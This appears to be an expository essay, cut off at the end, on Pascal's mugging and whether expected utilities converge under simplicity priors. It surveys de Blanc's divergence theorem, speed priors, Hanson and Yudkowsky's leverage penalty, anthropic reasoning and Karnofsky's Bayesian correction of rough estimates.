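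No program can compute the prior exactly, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, but programs can approximate it. The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. According to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), different choices change it only by a constant factor, but the factor can be large. A computer with a built-in instruction for "a being who runs our world as a simulation" would encode the mugger's story in very few bits. However, even a large constant factor cannot make a divergent sum of gains converge.

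### What 332 bits can offset

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky grants that this prior might deal with a mugger who promised to save only a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the offer is worth less than one life if describing it takes more than 332 bits, or about 42 typed characters. The mugger's powers are easy to state in English, but a program has to spell out the laws of the universe he comes from and the state of mind that leads him to make the offer. Yudkowsky compares this with explaining lightning by Thor, whose name is short but whose mind would take a much longer program to simulate than Maxwell's equations.

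The number of bits needed to offset a promise of *N* lives is the base-2 logarithm of *N*:

| Lives promised | Bits needed to offset them |
|---|---|
| Ten billion | 33 |
| A googol | 332 |
| A googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | About 1.6 times a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes |

To make a hypothesis improbable enough to offset a promised reward of a googolplex, its description would need more than 10²⁰ bits for every atom in the visible universe. The length needed grows with the logarithm of the reward, and for 3↑↑↑3, a tower of more than seven trillion threes, taking the logarithm removes only one three. Yet a few lines of code can compute either number.

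Raising the number of lives the mugger promises to save also doesn't add to the penalty for the rest of his story. Changing only the line that computes the number turns a program in which he saves a googol lives into one in which he saves a googolplex. If the new line is 50 bits longer, the prior falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵, while the number of lives rises by a factor of 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ − 100. Most large numbers are harder to describe. A typical hundred-digit number takes roughly 332 bits to state, so its prior is small enough to offset its size. The problem is the infinitely many numbers, like a googolplex, that can be described in far fewer bits than it would take to state their digits.

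### Why predictions converge and expected utilities do not

The same weights cause no difficulty for predictions, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1 or below 0. Suppose you work out the chance of rain tomorrow from the simplest hypotheses, and stop when the rest have a combined credence of one in a quadrillion. Including the rest could change your answer by at most one in a quadrillion.

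Now suppose you are working out the expected number of lives that five dollars will save. The hypotheses you left out can change the answer by any amount, since one with a credence of 10⁻³⁰ may involve a googolplex lives. Going further down the list of hypotheses doesn't help, because their contributions get larger. Even an agent who can predict everything she will observe almost perfectly may therefore have no option with a defined expected utility.

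### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* describes a decision problem without a mugger. An agent faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. She chooses an input, and her utility depends on the function's output. She has already tried finitely many inputs and knows the results. Her hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with those results, and may include uncomputable functions too. She assigns a positive probability to each of these computable functions.

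The proof also requires a computable lower bound on the prior probabilities. There must be an algorithm that takes any program and returns a positive number no higher than the probability of the hypothesis the program computes, if it computes one. The prior itself does not have to be computable, which is why the theorem covers the Solomonoff prior. Finding the *shortest* program for a hypothesis may be impossible, but measuring the length of a given program is easy. The shortest program is no longer than the given one, so 2 to the minus the measured length is a lower bound, up to a constant factor.

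Let *k* be an input that the agent has not tried, and let *B*(*j*) be the largest output that any of the first *j* programs returns when given *k*, ignoring programs that never return anything. For every computable function *f*, *B*(*j*) is greater than *f*(*j*) for infinitely many values of *j*. To see why, suppose some *f* were an exception. By adding a large enough constant to *f*, we would get a computable function *F* that is greater than *B* everywhere. The standard recursion theorem lets us write a program that finds its own number *j* on the list and returns *F*(*j*). But *B*(*j*) is at least as large as anything program *j* returns when given *k*, so *F*(*j*) cannot be greater than *B*(*j*), which is a contradiction.

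To turn these large outputs into large utilities, De Blanc takes, for each *j*, the program among the first *j* that returns *B*(*j*), and builds a new hypothesis from it. For inputs the agent has already tried, the new hypothesis returns the results she saw. For any other input, it runs the old program on *k*, searches for an output whose utility is at least *B*(*j*) in absolute value, and returns that output. The search always succeeds if the utility function is computable and unbounded, or if some unbounded computable function never exceeds the absolute value of utility. The new hypothesis fits all the agent's evidence because it contains a copy of that evidence.

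Building these hypotheses is a mechanical procedure, so their floors are computable too. Let *q*(*j*) be 1 divided by the lowest floor among the hypotheses built from the first *j* programs, rounded up. Since *q* is computable, *B*(*j*) is at least *q*(*j*) for infinitely many *j*, and for each of these

probability × |utility| ≥ (1/*q*(*j*)) × *B*(*j*) ≥ 1.

The expected utility of choosing *k* is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of size at least 1, which cannot converge. Conversely, if utility never exceeds some limit in absolute value, the sum converges and expected utility stays within the same limit. So under de Blanc's conditions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

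The steepness of the simplicity penalty doesn't matter, provided that the penalty is computable. A prior that replaced 2 to the power of the program's length with 3↑↑↑(length) would give a ten-bit hypothesis a probability close to zero, but it would still have a computable floor, and *B* would still overtake that floor infinitely often.

The proof can be adjusted slightly so that its hypotheses do not cancel when the agent compares two inputs she has not tried. In the original proof, each hypothesis pays the same for every untried input. In the adjusted version, each pays off only on *k* and returns some fixed number for every other untried input. The difference in expected utility between *k* and any other untried input then also has infinitely many terms of size at least 1, so the cancellation that Hiller and Hasan rely on is no easier to get here than convergence.

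### What the theorem leaves open

The LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* proposed a prior of 3/4ⁱ for the *i*th world, with a payoff of at most 2ⁱ in that world, so that the expected utility is at most 3. Commenters pointed out that the author had chosen the list of worlds as well as their probabilities, whereas de Blanc requires every computable function that fits the data, including many with much larger payoffs. The author eventually accepted this.

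Another commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility. Priors built from the utility function in this way can make expected utility converge. They do not meet the condition of de Blanc's theorem, so the theorem does not rule them out. To compute a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability, you would have to run its program to find out how much utility it yields, and the program might never finish.

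One commenter therefore thought the result was easy to oversell, calling it an artifact of the "weird constraint" that the floor imposes. He is right that the result depends mostly on the floor. But the constraint is hard to avoid when judging hypotheses by simplicity alone, because any positive prior that can be computed from a program's text satisfies it. To avoid it, a prior has to take account of what happens in the world the program describes, such as how long that world lasts or how many people live in it.

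The post argues instead that we could keep unbounded utility if we were allowed to give zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that no one has absolutely ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. De Blanc's hypotheses are of this type, since each one matches the past and then predicts something unrelated to it.

### An agent that keeps acting

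Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, she acts and receives a perception, which may depend on everything she has done so far. A policy is a rule for choosing her next action from the history so far, and her utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of perceptions.

Because no program can read an infinite sequence to the end, de Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if a program can compute arbitrarily high lower bounds on the utility of some sequences after reading only their beginnings. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If losses are computably unbounded too, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

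The proof again builds environments that match the past and then deliver an enormous utility. Learning does not help the agent, because these environments predicted everything she has seen. Their probabilities cannot fall when she updates on her evidence.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid divergent expected utilities: a bounded utility function, an uncomputable one, one that does not depend only on perceptions, and a smaller set of hypotheses. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Utility is also bounded in recent work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward under a version of the Solomonoff prior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue utility functions other than reward, but require them to be continuous, which means roughly that the distant future of a history must make little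 difference to its value. They need this to guarantee that a best policy exists. For example, an agent that could collect 1 − 1/*t* by stopping at step *t* has no best policy, because it would always do better to wait one more step. In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, every continuous utility function is also bounded, so the divergence never arises.

An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations. De Blanc's example is an agent who values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's expected utility is finite under his illustrative prior, which gives program number *i* a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, because that program cannot produce a sequence much more complex than the number *i* itself. Under the Solomonoff prior, however, the expected utility is infinite. Sequences that spell out a binary number of *n* digits have a combined weight of at least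 a constant times 1/*n*², and most of them have a complexity of about *n* or more. Their contribution to expected utility therefore falls no faster than 1/*n*, and the sum of these contributions over all *n* is infinite.

Some unbounded utility functions have expected utilities that converge under the Solomonoff prior, but they must grow extraordinarily slowly. Suppose that any number of happy lives below 3↑↑↑3 were worth 2 units, any number from there up to 4↑↑↑4 were worth 3 units, and so on. This function is computable and unbounded, so its expected utilities diverge. Anyone willing to accept a utility function that grows even more slowly has little reason to object to a bounded one.

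### Utility that depends on the world

De Blanc suspected that his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to caring about your perception of your family and friends instead of about *them*. Another LessWrong post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, removes the assumption by defining utility over the agent's actions and the program that runs the world, to stop the agent from tampering with its own inputs to make things look good. The post notes that expected utility might not converge if utility is unbounded, and assumes a bound from then on.

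An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, argues that expected utility would diverge. It describes a program whose code contains every observation you have made so far. After producing these observations, the program simulates one long and happy human life *m*↑↑↑*m* times, for some number *m*. If utility is proportional to the number of lives, it grows as *m*↑↑↑*m*. The program's length is a constant *C* plus about log₂ *m* bits to specify *m*, so its prior is about 2^(−*C*)/*m*, and the sum of prior times utility over all *m* diverges.

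The constant is huge, but it does not grow with *m*. Yudkowsky estimates that visual information flows into the brain at about a million bits per second, which comes to about 2.5 quadrillion bits in eighty years. A penalty of that many bits divides the prior by a number with about 760 trillion digits. That would offset 3↑↑4 lives, a number with 3.6 trillion digits, but not 3↑↑5 lives, let alone the 3↑↑↑3 lives that the program simulates when *m* is 3.

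The argument assumes that identical lives count separately and that one part of the computation is the real universe while the rest is only preparation. The note also lists other difficulties, such as that a program might store the result of one life and look it up again instead of living it, which makes it unclear how many lives there have been. For other utility functions, the note suggests a program that searches for worlds of provably high value and then runs them, but the search must not create terrible worlds. These issues are unsettled, so the result is not a theorem like de Blanc's. Still, it suggests that his first way out works in few cases. An agent who thinks that copies add nothing can still face a program that generates ever longer and more varied lives, and if she puts no limit on how good those lives can be, the same growth occurs.

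### Penalties on running time and memory

The remaining option is to consider fewer hypotheses, or to give some of them much less weight. Hypotheses whose programs take a very long time to run are obvious candidates. Yudkowsky noted in *Pascal's Mugging* that the usual measures of simplicity count a program's length but ignore its running time and memory, and he asked whether we should penalize those too.

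Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, develop Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 proposal for priors that give less weight to programs that run longer. In their version, a program *p* that takes *t* steps contributes 2^(−ℓ(*p*))/*t* instead of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). Strings that no program can print within *t* steps then have a combined probability of at most 1/*t*.

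Applied to the mugging, this makes the expected number of lives finite. Suppose that simulating a life takes at least *s* steps. A program that simulates *N* lives runs for at least *N* × *s* steps, so its contribution to the expected number of lives is at most

*N* × 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) / (*N* × *s*) = 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) / *s*.

The number of lives has dropped out. If each program describes one complete world, the weights 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) add up to at most 1, so the prior expectation is at most 1/*s*. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because a computable floor would require a way to tell how long any given program will run. (The divergence can return if utility grows faster than running time, for example if *N* lives are worth 2ᴺ.)

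A finite expectation can be large enough to justify paying the mugger. Suppose the ordinary world, in which he is lying, takes *T* steps to run, and a world in which he is honest takes *s* steps for each life he saves. If the program for the honest mugger is *d* bits longer, the odds that he will save *N* lives are about 2⁻ᵈ × *T*/(*N* × *s*), and the expected number of lives saved is about 2⁻ᵈ × *T*/*s* for every large *N*. Whether to pay then depends on whether the penalty for the extra bits, 2⁻ᵈ, offsets the running time of the ordinary world, *T*.

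A penalty on memory has to be steeper. A computer can simulate lives one after another in the same memory, and a counter that reaches *N* needs only about log₂ *N* bits. Dividing the prior by the amount of memory would leave a promise of *N* lives worth roughly *N*/log₂ *N*, which still grows without limit. Halving the prior for each bit of memory would offset *N*. But a program that repeats one happy life forever needs no counter, so its memory stays fixed and even this steeper penalty would not offset the endless lives.

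Yudkowsky called such penalties "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether explanations that take more computation really are less likely. If they are, he wrote, perhaps we should think that the universe is a rough simulation of a single mind, or that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since these would take less computation. If following 10⁸⁰ atoms takes 10⁸⁰ times as many steps as drawing the lights, dividing by running time favours the backdrop by 266 bits. The backdrop might still lose, because it has to match every telescope observation, and the code for that could easily be more than 266 bits longer than the code for the laws of physics. But simulating quantum physics exactly on an ordinary computer seems to take exponentially more steps as the number of particles grows. That amounts to a penalty of roughly one bit per particle, and no plausible backdrop would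 need that much extra code.

The objection has less force if all you want from a prior is good predictions. Filan and colleagues proved that when a sequence comes from a process whose probabilities a program can estimate reasonably quickly, predictions from their prior are nearly as good as those from the true process. An agent who cares only about her perceptions may not mind if the stars are painted on a backdrop. But someone who cares about what happens in distant galaxies needs to know whether they exist. A perfect backdrop would produce the same light as real galaxies, so no observation could offset the extra probability that the prior gives to the backdrop.

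## Priors that penalise hypotheses in which one person affects many

Dividing a world's prior by its running time cancels the size of a promised reward, but it is hard to see why a world that takes longer to run should be less likely to exist. Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty in an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. He thought it improbable that one person would be in a position to decide what happens to many others, whereas other readers had proposed a low prior for any state of the world in which many people are hurt.

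Yudkowsky developed Hanson's idea in *Pascal's Muggle* and called it a leverage penalty. It reduces the prior of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people one agent could affect if the hypothesis were true. Hanson commented that Yudkowsky had understood him correctly, and added that he expected people to think of new scenarios that would upset the solution.

### Why few people can decide the fates of many

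The first premise is that positions of great influence are necessarily rare. Yudkowsky allows for some shared responsibility by counting people as solely responsible for an outcome if the chain of causes leading to it runs through no more than ten people's decisions. He also assumes that only about ten decisions in anyone's life are important enough to settle their fate.

Each person's fate then rests with at most 10 × 10 = 100 people. In a world of *M* people, there are at most 100*M* pairs made up of a decider and someone whose fate she decides. Anyone who decides the fates of *N* people accounts for *N* of these pairs, so at most 100*M*/*N* people can be in that position. As a fraction of the population, that is

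(100*M*/*N*) / *M* = 100/*N*,

however large the world is. In a world of a trillion people, for example, no more than 100,000 of them can each decide the fates of a billion.

The second premise is that, before taking any evidence into account, including evidence of who and where you are, you should reason as if you were an agent picked at random from all agents. Your prior probability of being able to decide the fates of *N* people is then at most 100/*N*. Branwen wanted probability to fall at this rate in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, and Hanson's argument gives a reason for that rate that doesn't involve muggers or the wish to refuse them.

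A penalty based only on the number of people affected would not apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all 10¹⁸ happy days to Pascal himself. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described a similar case, in which a madman with an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship threatens to tie you up in the ship for 3↑↑↑3 years unless you pay him. Yudkowsky's answer is to count causal nodes, the individual events in a network of causes and effects. A life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains at least that many events, and only a few of them can determine how all the others go, so a randomly chosen event is very unlikely to be one of those few. Another commenter was unsure that this reasoning applies to the moments of a single life, since a person remembers her earlier moments but not her later ones. The argument also requires a finite network, because nobody can pick one of infinitely many nodes with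 equal probability. Yudkowsky suspects that if problems arise only in infinite networks, they are problems with infinity.

### Combining the penalty with a simplicity prior

If your prior for being able to save *N* people is exactly 1/*N*, then the mugger's offer is worth one life in expectation, whatever *N* is. Yudkowsky imagines someone who accepts this and haggles. She thinks one life for five dollars is fair, but asks whether the mugger would save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The probability of that is 500 times higher, so she pays the penny and still expects to save one life.

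As with Branwen's rate, the total over all hypotheses is still infinite. The hypothesis that a mugger can save 3↑↑↑3 people adds one expected life, the hypothesis that the mugger can save 3↑↑↑3 + 1 adds another, and so on.

Yudkowsky therefore applies both penalties. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for a world in which you can affect *N* people. The prior is 2^(−*K*) × 1/*N*, and the hypothesis contributes

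*N* × 2^(−*K*) × 1/*N* = 2^(−*K*)

expected lives. Because the weights 2^(−*K*) add up to at most 1, the expected number of lives that depend on you is also at most 1, or at most 100 if you keep the constant from the counting argument. Like the speed prior, this one has no computable floor, so it escapes de Blanc's theorem. Convergence again depends on utility growing no faster than the number of lives, so it would fail if saving *N* lives were worth *N*² units.

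The penalty also requires a limit on how much can happen to one person. A commenter imagined a being who runs simulated civilizations one after another and asks a few people in each for five dollars. In return, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If one person in a billion gets this offer, power over a googolplex others is fairly common, and a penalty based on the rarity of such power is much too small to offset the number of people affected. But if the people asked in every simulation refuse, each person gets about a billionth of a googolplex specks from refusals in the previous googolplex civilizations. The example defeats the penalty only if the last of those specks is as bad for a person as the first.

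### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky borrows the word "Muggle", which means someone without magic in the Harry Potter novels, for a person whose prior for being able to save a googolplex people is about one in a googolplex. In his story, the Muggle therefore turns the mugger away. The mugger's shabby clothes then become black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a keyboard. The Muggle now accepts that the mugger may well run the world as a simulation, but still gives almost no credence to the claim that five dollars will save a googolplex people. The mugger points to the green button that would save them, then vanishes.

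Raising a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky gives 10 to the power 10²⁶ as an absurdly generous upper limit on the likelihood ratio from a century of sensory data. His own assumptions, a million bits per second with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each, imply a lower limit of about 10 to the power 4 × 10¹⁶. Multiplying one in a googolplex by either number barely changes its exponent.

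One commenter objected that Yudkowsky was treating bits of data as bits of evidence. In the probability calculus, a single observation can overcome any prior if you were certain enough beforehand that you would not make it. The reply was that you cannot reasonably be that certain of not seeing the sky tear open, because you might hallucinate it. The reliability of your senses therefore limits the strength of your evidence, and more data of the same quality would not raise that limit nearly enough.

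A few days later, at the physics institute where the Muggle works, a colleague brings in simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The Muggle works out that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run the computations for a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so people alive today can affect a googolplex others. The Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong. Dividing the responsibility among everyone now living barely changes this, since even a ten-trillionth of a googolplex is 10 to the power (10¹⁰⁰ − 13).

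However, the Muggle's conclusion about the equations does not quite follow from Hanson's argument, which makes it improbable that there is a vast future *and* that you live before it. In a universe of a googolplex people, nearly everyone lives later, and some of them might have experiences exactly like the physicist's, in historical simulations or by hallucination. She can therefore accept the equations if she is willing to doubt that she is where she seems to be. More generally, Yudkowsky says that to believe you have leverage over *N* others, you must also believe that only about one being in *N* has experiences like yours.

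Nobody can meet this requirement when *N* is a googolplex. Suppose that only one being in 10 to the power 10²⁶ ever hallucinates a mugger opening the sky. A universe of a googolplex beings would still contain 10 to the power (10¹⁰⁰ − 10²⁶) who had that hallucination, so anyone who sees a mugger open the sky is almost certainly hallucinating. This is a better reason for disbelief than the Muggle gave, but the physicist may find it no more comfortable, because she can go on believing her equations only if she doubts that her institute is real.

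### Whether 226 bits are enough

Yudkowsky replies that stakes on the scale of the visible universe do not turn anyone into a Muggle. He supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About a hundred billion humans have lived so far, for a century or less each, and that whole future may depend on them. The prior probability of being one of them is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes take in far more data than that every second. If only early humans have experiences like yours, looking around the room should convince you that you are one.

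The same reasoning covers people who think they are special even among early humans. Suppose that 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Being one of them adds only about 23 bits of improbability, while being an early human accounts for nearly all the rest. If each early life is repeated in 10²⁰ simulations, your expected leverage shrinks by that factor but can still be very large.

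But the room is evidence only that you are an early human and not someone living in a distant galaxy a billion years from now. It is not evidence that anyone will ever live there, because the room would look the same whether the future holds 10⁸⁰ life-centuries or humanity dies out after a trillion lives of a century each. A randomly chosen life has a 1 in 10 chance of being among the first hundred billion if there are a trillion altogether, and a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance if there are 10⁸⁰. Reasoning as a random agent therefore favors early extinction by a factor of 10⁶⁸. To offset that, you would need 226 bits of evidence that the long future will happen, and evidence about the future is much harder to get than evidence about a room.

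This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity is unlikely to last long because otherwise we would be implausibly early members of it. Yudkowsky worried that his prior might "imply anything crazy on anthropic problems", meaning problems about what to infer from one's own existence and position. A commenter wrote out the combined prior formally and found that it shifts probability toward doomsday. The leverage penalty rests on the same premise as the doomsday argument, so anyone who finds that argument absurd has as much reason to be suspicious of the penalty.

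### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky has another reply, which applies even to promises as large as 3↑↑↑3 lives. Suppose the agent starts with a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3 that the mugger is honest, and refuses to pay when she has only his word. The hole that then opens in the sky is a billion times more probable if he is honest, so her credence rises to 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Paying now saves a billion lives in expectation, and she hands over the five dollars. She would do the same if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives, because the number he names cancels and the value of paying is exactly proportional to the strength of her evidence.

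But the calculation leaves out the simplicity penalty. If describing the mugger's world takes 332 bits, the penalty reduces the value of paying by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰, from a billion lives to 10⁻⁹¹ of a life. She should then keep her money until his evidence amounts to roughly 332 bits. That seems sensible, since she would need about as much evidence to believe any other story of the same complexity.

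Yudkowsky said that the reasoning seemed "overly clever" and made him nervous. The agent pays the mugger five dollars while practically certain that she is doing no good. She would even bet her house against a penny that he is lying. Yudkowsky says that in her place he would conclude that his prior had been mistaken, rather than simply update it.

Avoiding swindlers is a sound practical reason to pay only after someone opens the sky, but it can't replace the penalty in explaining her behavior if her utility is unbounded. Hardly anyone can open the sky, whereas someone who pays on the strength of a story will meet more people with stories. Yet being swindled every day for the rest of her life would cost her a finite amount, and without a penalty on the prior, the remote chance that one of the muggers is honest outweighs any such loss.

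### Bystanders and lottery winners

One commenter asked whether bystanders who hear the mugger's offer are free to believe it, since they have no leverage themselves. If they are, a bystander might step forward to urge the victim to pay, and his friends might pull him back because his involvement would make success much less likely.

The counting argument also applies to bystanders. If at most 100 people in *N* can decide the fates of *N* others, and 50 bystanders are within earshot of each of them, then at most 5,000 people in *N* are bystanders to such an event, so being near the decisive person is almost as improbable as being that person. A reply to the comment therefore suggested treating the leverage penalty as a special case of a penalty on unusual locations.

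Another commenter proposed a lottery as a model. Suppose, using smaller numbers than the original, that 10²⁰ people live on a planet and one of them wins a lottery. Someone claiming to be a lottery official comes to her door and asks for her identity card. But one person in a billion has dressed up as a lottery official that day to steal somebody's card, so there are 10¹¹ impostors and only one real official. The winner should assume that her visitor is an impostor, and so should her neighbors, who have the same evidence. The commenter concluded that the penalty depends on the ratio of honest officials to impostors. A mugger could then try to evade the penalty by describing a world with few people and few impostors, such as one where a single person receives 3↑↑↑3 years of happiness. That brings back the disputed step of treating the moments of one life as different people.

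If a mugger really did save a googolplex lives, only the people present would have to think it practically impossible. A googolplex people far away could read about it in their history books. Since that would be a common experience in that world, the penalty would not prevent them from believing it.

### Worlds with more observers

Hanson's second premise, that you should reason as a randomly chosen agent, can be interpreted in two ways. Under the self-sampling assumption, you decide how probable each possible world is, then treat yourself as a random member of the actual world's population. Under the self-indication assumption, you also weight each world's probability by the number of observers in it. AlexMennen's LessWrong post *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* gives a simple case in which one person or two people exist, with equal prior probability. Self-sampling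 keeps the probabilities equal, while self-indication gives the two-person world a probability of 2/3.

The leverage penalty survives only under self-sampling. Compare an ordinary world of *M* people with a larger one in which the mugger controls the fates of *N* people, and suppose that one person in each has exactly your experiences. Let the larger world be a million times less probable on grounds of simplicity. According to self-sampling, the odds in favor of the larger world are

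10⁻⁶ × *M*/*N*,

because you are much less likely to be that one person in the larger population. Self-indication multiplies these odds by *N*/*M*, which takes them back to 10⁻⁶. The penalty has gone, and a large enough *N* will again decide what you do.

The answer to a case raised in the comments on *Pascal's Muggle* depends on whether one accepts self-sampling or self-indication. In a fairly small world, someone builds a computer of unlimited power and uses it to run *N* happy lives. Each simulated person sees a floating sign stating that she is in a simulation. You see no sign, so if you are in such a world, you are one of the few people outside the computer and may have enormous leverage. Yudkowsky first answered that the missing sign is evidence with a vast likelihood ratio, which makes a vast change of opinion reasonable. He then conceded that the case sounded like a problem. He wondered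 whether the missing sign might instead be evidence against being in such a world, as it is under self-sampling, but noticed that this would revive the doomsday argument. A commenter also pointed out that Hanson himself accepts self-indication, under which a world with only one copy of your observations gets no penalty for its size.

Self-indication has its own awkward consequence. If two physical theories are equally simple but one implies a trillion times more observers, self-indication makes that theory a trillion times more probable than the other before anyone has done an experiment.

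AlexMennen argues that people who value every life equally should still bet as self-indication recommends. Suppose everyone who exists in the two-person case can bet on which world is actual. A correct bet on the two-person world pays twice, once for each person, so if you care equally about all the winnings, you should accept odds of up to 2 to 1. This reasoning is "updateless" because you choose a policy for everyone in your situation without first updating on which of them you are.

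He had used this approach against the leverage penalty in an example with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A powerful being in disguise approaches one copy and will kill all the rest if that copy refuses to pay. No copy is chosen in advance as the one you are likely to be, so the penalty does not apply. A policy of paying costs five dollars and saves almost all the copies.

Other people answered that he had left out a much more probable hypothesis. There might be 3↑↑↑3 copies and no powerful being, only ordinary impostors who approach, say, one copy in ten billion. A policy of paying would then waste five dollars about 3↑↑↑3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times, so refusing would be the better policy. AlexMennen grants this but adds a hypothesis with (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 meet a genuine being that controls 3↑↑↑3 others each, which makes paying better. His opponent can then propose a population of the same size with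 impostors, AlexMennen can raise the number of copies to (3↑↑↑3)³, and so on. He compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which looks like 0 or 1 depending on how you group the terms, but has no value.

Under self-indication, the probability that the mugger is honest is also undefined if a simplicity prior is all that limits the size of the population. That probability is the expected number of people whom honest muggers approach, divided by the expected number whom any mugger approaches, and both numbers are then infinite. Supporters of the penalty want it because they value each additional life as much as the last, but if AlexMennen is right, that is also a reason to reject the self-sampling on which the penalty depends.

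### Dividing a world's weight among its inhabitants

Yudkowsky asked whether the combined prior could match the actual frequencies in any single reality, which would show that the simplicity penalty and the leverage penalty are at least consistent with each other. He borrowed the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible world exists. He then supposed that each world gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2^(−*K*) and divides it equally among all its causal nodes. (He chose a silly name to remind himself that he did not understand what it referred to.) In a world with 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each node gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of that world's share. The total over all worlds is at most 1, and someone picked at random in proportion to the fluid would have leverage as rarely as the combined prior implies.

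Several commenters complained that nobody could test this, but they took Yudkowsky to be claiming more than he was. He wanted to show that the two penalties can both be true at once, and did not say that all these worlds exist.

One commenter turned the picture into a formula. Take a program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) that runs for *t* steps, and let *n* be the number of those steps that belong to observers with exactly your evidence. The weight of the program is then

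2^(−ℓ(*p*)) × *n*/*t*.

This weight is the same as the one Filan and colleagues give a program in their speed prior, except for the factor *n*. It increases with the *density* of observers like you, so a universe a trillion times larger gains no weight if it has the same proportion of them. This prior therefore does not favour populous theories as self-indication does.

The commenter lists other strange consequences of this prior. Suppose two programs are equally long. In one, one step in every million belongs to someone with your evidence; in the other, which is more like the universe we seem to inhabit, one step in 10⁴⁰ does. The first is 10³⁴ times more probable. The prior therefore favors worlds packed with computers that simulate people like us, and worlds in which civilizations collapse and start again many times without ever spreading to the stars. It also counts an observer whose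 mind takes more steps to run as more than one observer. It again favors a painted backdrop over real galaxies, because nearly all the steps in a universe with real galaxies go to places where nobody is thinking.

AlexMennen considers using such a measure without penalising the prior. Each experience has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and utility is the sum of each experience's goodness multiplied by its weight. If there is a limit to how good one experience can be, total utility is bounded and every expected utility converges. Suppose an agent estimates her weight at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the mugger claims to control minds with 3↑↑↑3 times her weight. Because all weights add up to 1, his claim can be true only if her weight is at most 1/3↑↑↑3. If she gives that less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, she should keep her money, because by her own estimate nobody can affect more than 10¹⁰⁰ times her weight.

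He is not persuaded that any such measure exists, and thinks it would be wrong to be certain that one does. An agent who accepts that there may be no such measure still needs preferences for that case. She could adopt some measure merely to describe what she cares about, but then he sees no good reason to care more about an experience in one part of the universe than about the same experience in another.

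The two approaches can recommend the same choices, as a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noted. Hanson and Yudkowsky apply the factor 1/*N* to the probability, but applying it to the value instead, so that each person counts for less when there are more people, gives the same product, 2^(−*K*) × 1/*N* × *N*. The two approaches permit quite different beliefs, however. If the factor belongs to the value, the physicist can accept her colleague's equations and her own place in history, and the man under the burning sky can believe what he sees. But neither can then say that a googolplex lives matter a googolplex times as much as one.

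## Priors drawn from past experience

The counting argument for the leverage penalty considers every world an agent might inhabit, but an agent could instead base its prior on what acts have achieved in the actual world. Most gifts of five dollars do a little good, a few do much more, and none is known to have saved a googolplex lives. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in its blog post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that the mugger's offer be treated as a very rough estimate of what five dollars can do and corrected using such experience.

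Karnofsky was mainly arguing against donors who multiply several guesses together and take the product as a charity's expected value. He compares the correction he wants to a formula from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their readers' scores. The site in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, while one with a hundred gets 4.88. Karnofsky thinks a poorly supported claim about a charity should move our estimate of its value as little as a few glowing reviews move a beer's score.

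### How the correction works

Suppose an agent's prior for the value of an act is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The unit is simply the typical spread in the value of her acts.) Someone now estimates that a particular act is worth *X*, and the errors in such estimates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Bayes' theorem tells her to average the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

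(1 × 0 + (1/σ²) × *X*) / (1 + 1/σ²) = *X*/(1 + σ²).

Karnofsky supposes that the mugger's estimate is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so he sets σ equal to *X*. The act is then worth *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is close to 1/*X* when *X* is large. The last column of the table shows what the act would be worth to someone who instead gave a 99.99 percent chance that the claim was worthless.

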